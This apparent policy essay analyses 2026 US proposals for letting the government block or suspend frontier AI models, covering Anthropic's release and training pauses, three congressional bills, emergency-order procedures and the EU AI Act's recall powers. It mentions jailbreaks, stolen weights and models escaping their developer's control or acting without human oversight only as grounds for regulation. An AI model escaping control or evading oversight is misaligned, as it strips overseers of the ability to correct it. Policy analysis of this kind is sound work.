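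Providers can get part of that benefit by checking who owns a customer. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Amodei has said that Anthropic turned away companies under Chinese control. An ownership rule is much easier to apply than a nationality rule, because the provider checks each company once instead of every employee. It also lets a Chinese engineer at a Dutch hospital keep access, though a front company might get around it.

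### The November pause and the weights

At the end of November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. In October, Amodei had said that the company previously held back Mythos for four months.

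The decision is a reason for caution about the good test results. Fable 5 had withstood FAR.AI's attacks in July, and Anthropic had more reason than anyone to trust its own classifiers, but it still concluded that they would be inadequate for the next generation. A classifier that misses one harmful request in a hundred may be acceptable when the model is slightly better than its rivals, but the same miss rate becomes more serious as the model improves.

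Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. But Anthropic will decide when its classifiers meet the standard. The standard is also Anthropic's own, so a competitor with weaker classifiers doesn't have to wait.

On the same day, Amodei announced a separate delay, which some news reports confused with the release pause. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

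Better classifiers can't replace work on securing the weights, because all the controls at the point of use run on the provider's servers. A thief who copied the weights of Fable 5.2 would have Mythos 5.2, and could use it without an identity check or an account that the provider could close. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also run it without these controls. Pausing a release doesn't remove the risk of theft either, since the weights exist from the day training ends.

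## Writing a power to block models into law

Anthropic alone decides when its November pause ends. A statute could let a public official make that kind of decision for every developer. By 23 July, three of the four House members who questioned Lutnick in June had sponsored bills of this kind. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, lists Obernolte and Scott Franklin among the sponsors of one. Ted Lieu introduced another, the AI Kill Switch Act, and his office complained that Commerce had been forced to "awkwardly use an export law" in June.

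Congress could create the power in a sentence. Most of the argument is about the conditions.

### What Anthropic asked for

In June 2026 Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block a model's deployment after an outside party has assessed it, with safeguards to stop officials from favoring some companies over others. The power would apply to his own company, Anthropic, which counts in the proposal's favor. But Anthropic already pays for much of the testing that such a law would require of its rivals, and it was the developer with the most to fear from official favoritism.

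By October the company had a draft bill, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays its main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell Commerce. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

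Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns, and that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He has a point, because nothing known about Amazon's finding comes close to the draft's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Anthropic lost two models under a vague standard, then drafted a precise one that both would almost certainly have passed. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had been promoting since June.

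### Three bills in December

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious proposals before Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. In September, by contrast, Senate negotiators had wanted to combine a power to block models with federal preemption of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

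The threshold and emergency power given here for the FRONTIER Act come from the version of July, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| **Who decides** | Commerce | Commerce | Commerce |
| **Who tests** | Licensed private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government staff inside the companies |
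| **Starting point** | Release allowed unless the government steps in | No release without approval | Tests before internal or outside use |
| **Threshold** | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | The regulator's approval | Government safety standards, or unacceptable danger |
| **Emergency action** | Secretary can suspend development or use | Less need for it, since approval comes first | Secretary can order a halt |
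| **Status on 5 December** | Revised, without Obernolte | Announced 3 December | Discussion draft of 2 December |

The SAFE AI Act, which goes furthest, would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. MONITOR would legally require something like what OpenAI went through in June, when no such law existed.

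All three bills will probably lapse unpassed when this Congress ends in early January and have to be reintroduced in the next. Democrats will control that Congress, but President Trump could veto a bill, and he expressly ruled out a licensing requirement in his June executive order. His administration keeps adding demands without a statute. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

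### Who decides

Commerce is the obvious choice because CAISI is already there. But the department also exists to promote American business, and it has just used this power badly. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have a new Under Secretary for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, run the system. If the act had been in force in June, Lutnick, as secretary, would have chosen the official whose advice he needed.

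Other bills would put different departments in charge. Rep. Ted Lieu's bill would let Homeland Security issue emergency orders, but would require it to consult Commerce and the director of national intelligence, according to his office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). An earlier Senate bill would put testing in the Department of Energy and keep advanced systems off the market until they met its criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Energy runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has secure buildings and scientists with clearances, and it isn't responsible for promoting chip exports.

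Which department Congress picks may matter less than whether the same people test the model and decide what to do about it. If CAISI had to put its finding in writing before the Secretary acted, a Secretary who ignored the finding would have to explain why. In an emergency, that finding could be a page long. A second signature, from a department with no stake in the dispute, would also take only a few hours. Export law now instead requires more departments to grant a license than to demand one.

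### How dangerous is too dangerous

The July text of FRONTIER uses the same casualty and damage figures as Anthropic's draft and applies them to a single incident. It covers more causes, including chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

Figures like these describe only the size of the harm. The bill requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" without stating how likely it has to be. One official might call a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 billion loss material (an expected loss of $1 million), while another might require a 1-in-10 chance (an expected loss of $100 million). Anthropic's draft narrows this by requiring the risk to be imminent, but officials may then have to wait until an attack is close, when they would have little time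 to review test results.

Under FRONTIER, a model's safeguards are adequate if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is sensible in principle, because a model that speeds up vaccine research should be allowed more risk than one that writes advertising copy. But in practice, an official at the Commerce Department would have to compare millions of hours of saved office work with a small chance of many deaths, and two honest people could reach very different answers.

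Congress also has to decide whether it matters that other models can do the same thing, which was Anthropic's main argument in June. FRONTIER excludes risk from information that anyone can get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer couldn't excuse its model's answer by showing that a competitor's model gives the same one. That avoids the main weakness of a relative scale like Anthropic's, but it could also let an official shut down one company's model for something that five other models do. A statute could keep FRONTIER's absolute test and add a duty to run the same test on comparable models and treat them alike, which would also be the most useful guard against favoritism.

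### Whose tests, and who gets to see the evidence

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that claims about AI safety still rest on tests by developers or by assessors the developers have chosen. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to Senate leaders with Consumer Reports, FAR.AI and others to ask for mandatory independent audits and standards set by the government (ARI, 2026). Schiff had already argued for independent monitors inside the companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

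Private verifiers can hire quickly and pay well, but they have a conflict of interest if the developers they evaluate pay them. Anthropic's draft would allow such payments as long as they don't depend on the result, though an evaluator who wants next year's contract would still have a reason to be lenient. The July FRONTIER text handles this better by taking away a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had found the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer didn't carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but the penalty may come years after they are paid.

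Government testing avoids the conflict. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that because there are only about five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than an industry of private assessors built from scratch.

Some evidence will be secret, such as an intercepted message showing that a foreign service has a working jailbreak. American courts have dealt with this before. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Two years later, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence and reply to it, even though the case concerned national security. A statute on AI models could grant at least the same right, and could also let company staff or lawyers with clearances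 see the classified evidence. If nobody at the company has a clearance, a judge can read that evidence alone, but a judge who hears only the government's explanation of a technical test would find it hard to spot a mistake in it.

### Emergency orders

Officials who learn of a universal jailbreak don't have time to hold a hearing before blocking the model, but they can hold one soon afterwards. Aviation law offers a fairly good example. The Federal Aviation Administration can revoke a pilot's certificate immediately in an emergency. The pilot then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there was an emergency, and the board has five days to decide.

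An order against a model could follow a similar timetable.

1. **At once.** The official signs an order that names the model, the finding and the change that would end the restriction. It covers only the dangerous use if the provider can block that separately.
2. **Within 48 hours.** The company gets the evidence and can ask an outside reviewer to decide whether there is an emergency.
3. **Within a week.** The reviewer answers, and can suspend the order.
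4. **After 14 days.** The order lapses unless the official renews it, with new written reasons and after hearing the company.
5. **After the repair.** The government publishes the order and its reasons, without the details that would help an attacker.

The June order would have reached the 14-day limit on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted it. He would have had to explain that day why Fable 5 should stay off while Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was restored to more than 100 institutions. Commerce's vetting of those institutions may have justified the difference, but Lutnick has not given that explanation to anyone outside the negotiations.

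The drawback of short limits is that an official may renew an order automatically, as often happens with national emergencies, or spend the two weeks preparing for the hearing instead of testing the repair. The written condition for ending the order helps because both sides then know what to work on. For example, the order might end when a certain attack fails in a retest.

The government can announce on the first day that an order exists, since the model's customers will notice the block anyway. It can withhold the technical reasons until the developer has fixed the flaw, up to a maximum delay so that they don't stay secret forever if the repair is never finished.

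### Which courts

Congress exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act. Unless it did the same for orders under a new statute, that law would apply to them, and a judge could review whether the evidence supported them. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "due process" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Leaving judicial review in place would be the simplest way to keep that promise.

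Ordinary courts are slow, though, and few judges can tell a narrow jailbreak from a universal one. A small standing panel with technical staff could answer the urgent question within days and leave legal questions to the courts. Its members would need fixed terms and should not work for the department that signs the orders.

### The European power

The European Union already has a law of this kind. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. The rules for such models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's power to enforce the rules started only in August 2026, so there is hardly any record of its use to judge it by.

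The procedure is more gradual than the American one of June.

1. A scientific panel of independent experts can warn the Commission about a model.
2. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts, and can demand access to it.
3. The Office can open a structured dialogue, in which the provider may offer commitments. The Commission can make these binding and close the case.
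4. If that fails, the Commission can request a restriction, withdrawal or recall.
5. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights of EU product-safety law. The Commission has to give the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it. Before acting, it normally has to allow the provider at least ten working days to reply. In an urgent case it can act first, but then has to hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The provider can also challenge the decision in the EU courts, although this doesn't automatically suspend it.

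The weakness of Article 93 is its threshold for recalls. The Commission may demand safety improvements when an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. A recall is far harsher, but the article requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate". EU courts expect measures to be proportionate, which should stop the Commission from recalling a model over missing paperwork, but a developer can't tell from the article what would trigger a recall.

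Amazon's finding would probably have led to step 2 or 3 in Brussels. Lutnick's settlement with Anthropic resembles step 3, since it also ended a case with commitments about future conduct. However, a binding commitment in Europe needs a formal decision, while the exact terms of Anthropic's commitments are secret.

### June under the FRONTIER Act

If the July version of FRONTIER had been in full force on 9 June, it wouldn't have mattered whether answering a prompt is an export, because that version applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and made available for others to use.

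The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which presumably includes Anthropic. As a first step, before Fable 5 launched, a licensed verifier would have examined Anthropic's safety framework and safeguards and sent a report to Commerce. Anthropic wouldn't have needed approval, so the model would probably have gone on sale as it did.

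Under FRONTIER, Amazon's report would have arrived much as it did in June. The bill's list of critical safety incidents includes stolen weights, loss of control and actual catastrophic harm, but not a jailbreak alone. Jassy could at least have called an Under Secretary for AI Security instead of the Treasury Secretary, and the Under Secretary would have had a verifier's report on the same safeguards.

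According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July bill would let the Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment. To suspend Fable 5, Lutnick would presumably have had to show an "imminent catastrophic risk", and he would have struggled to do that with Amazon's findings. Published exploits already exist for many catalogued flaws, and the bill excludes that kind of public information. The planted flaws are a harder case for Anthropic, because nobody had published anything about them and the bill doesn't accept another AI model as a public source. But finding a planted bug in a test program is still far from causing a $1 billion loss. Lutnick's better argument would have been that the same wording might unlock much more serious attacks, and he would have needed someone to test that.

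If Lutnick had gone ahead anyway, the order would have covered everyone, so Anthropic wouldn't have had to work out which users were foreign. He would have had to defend his reasons in court, and Anthropic could have sued the same evening unless Congress had added an exemption. A judge might still have left Fable 5 off for a few days while reading the report. Anthropic would then have had a ruling based on the evidence instead of a settlement.

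Under either MONITOR or SAFE, the argument would have taken place before 9 June. Under MONITOR, Anthropic would have appealed a refusal before anyone depended on the model. Under SAFE, government testers would already have been working inside the company and might have tried Amazon's wording themselves.

### Would a license protect the big labs?

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. Critics have suspected since then that licenses would mainly keep out smaller competitors.

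FRONTIER's thresholds largely answer this objection, because its strictest duties fall on the biggest companies. But even the middle tier requires both $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so it would leave out a lab that has spent $10 billion on a dangerous model but hasn't sold anything. A threshold based on what the model can do would fit better, although developers would have to run some tests to find out whether the law applies. The objection applies more strongly to MONITOR, because a newcomer earns nothing from its model while it waits for approval.

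### Slow laws and thin expertise

Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verifiers, said in a statement on Capitol Releases that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with". He would leave the methods to competing verifiers who are accountable for the results. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* is more hopeful, citing how Obernolte and Trahan turned a 269-page discussion draft into an introduced bill in seven weeks. But bills move more slowly after they are introduced. By 17 September, committees had approved 11 AI bills and none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

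The usual reply is that Congress should write the procedure into the statute and let the regulator update the numbers. FRONTIER's July text does this only in part, because it lets the Under Secretary raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, dangerous models could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could lower it to cover them.

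SAFE has a different timing problem. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, but the Secretary would get the power to halt models almost immediately. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the Secretary could halt a model that spring, but the standards for judging models wouldn't apply until September 2028. Until then, the Secretary would have only a general phrase about "serious and immediate danger" as guidance. Congress could fix this by having the appeal and the duty to give reasons start on the same day as the emergency power.

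The shortage of experts is harder to fix. The Institute for Security and Technology says that a required review before release is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. If a small team has to approve every frontier model, it will either delay good models or approve models without proper scrutiny. FRONTIER would let the Under Secretary set up expert panels. SAFE's evaluators would learn a lot by working inside the companies, though they might also adopt the companies' views. Neither the shortage nor that risk is a reason to prefer the June arrangement, in which officials had the same shortage of experts and didn't have to explain their decisions.

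### A lawful switch can still be misused

Someone who worries about political abuse might reasonably prefer no statute. A clumsy power is hard to use often, and officials may act sooner if they have a proper law to rely on. Written reasons don't prevent bad motives either. The Pentagon had statutes and a memorandum to support its action against Anthropic, and two courts still disagreed about whether the action was retaliation.

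But Commerce has already used a kill switch without such a statute, and could use it again. A statute that required testing of rival models would at least force a Secretary who wanted to punish one company to find some reason why the others passed.

For this to work, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to restrict access to a hosted model on safety grounds. If "is informed" letters stay available for the same purpose, an official who wants to avoid the deadlines and hearings can send a letter instead. The Remote Access Security Act would make that easier by removing the best legal argument against the letters.
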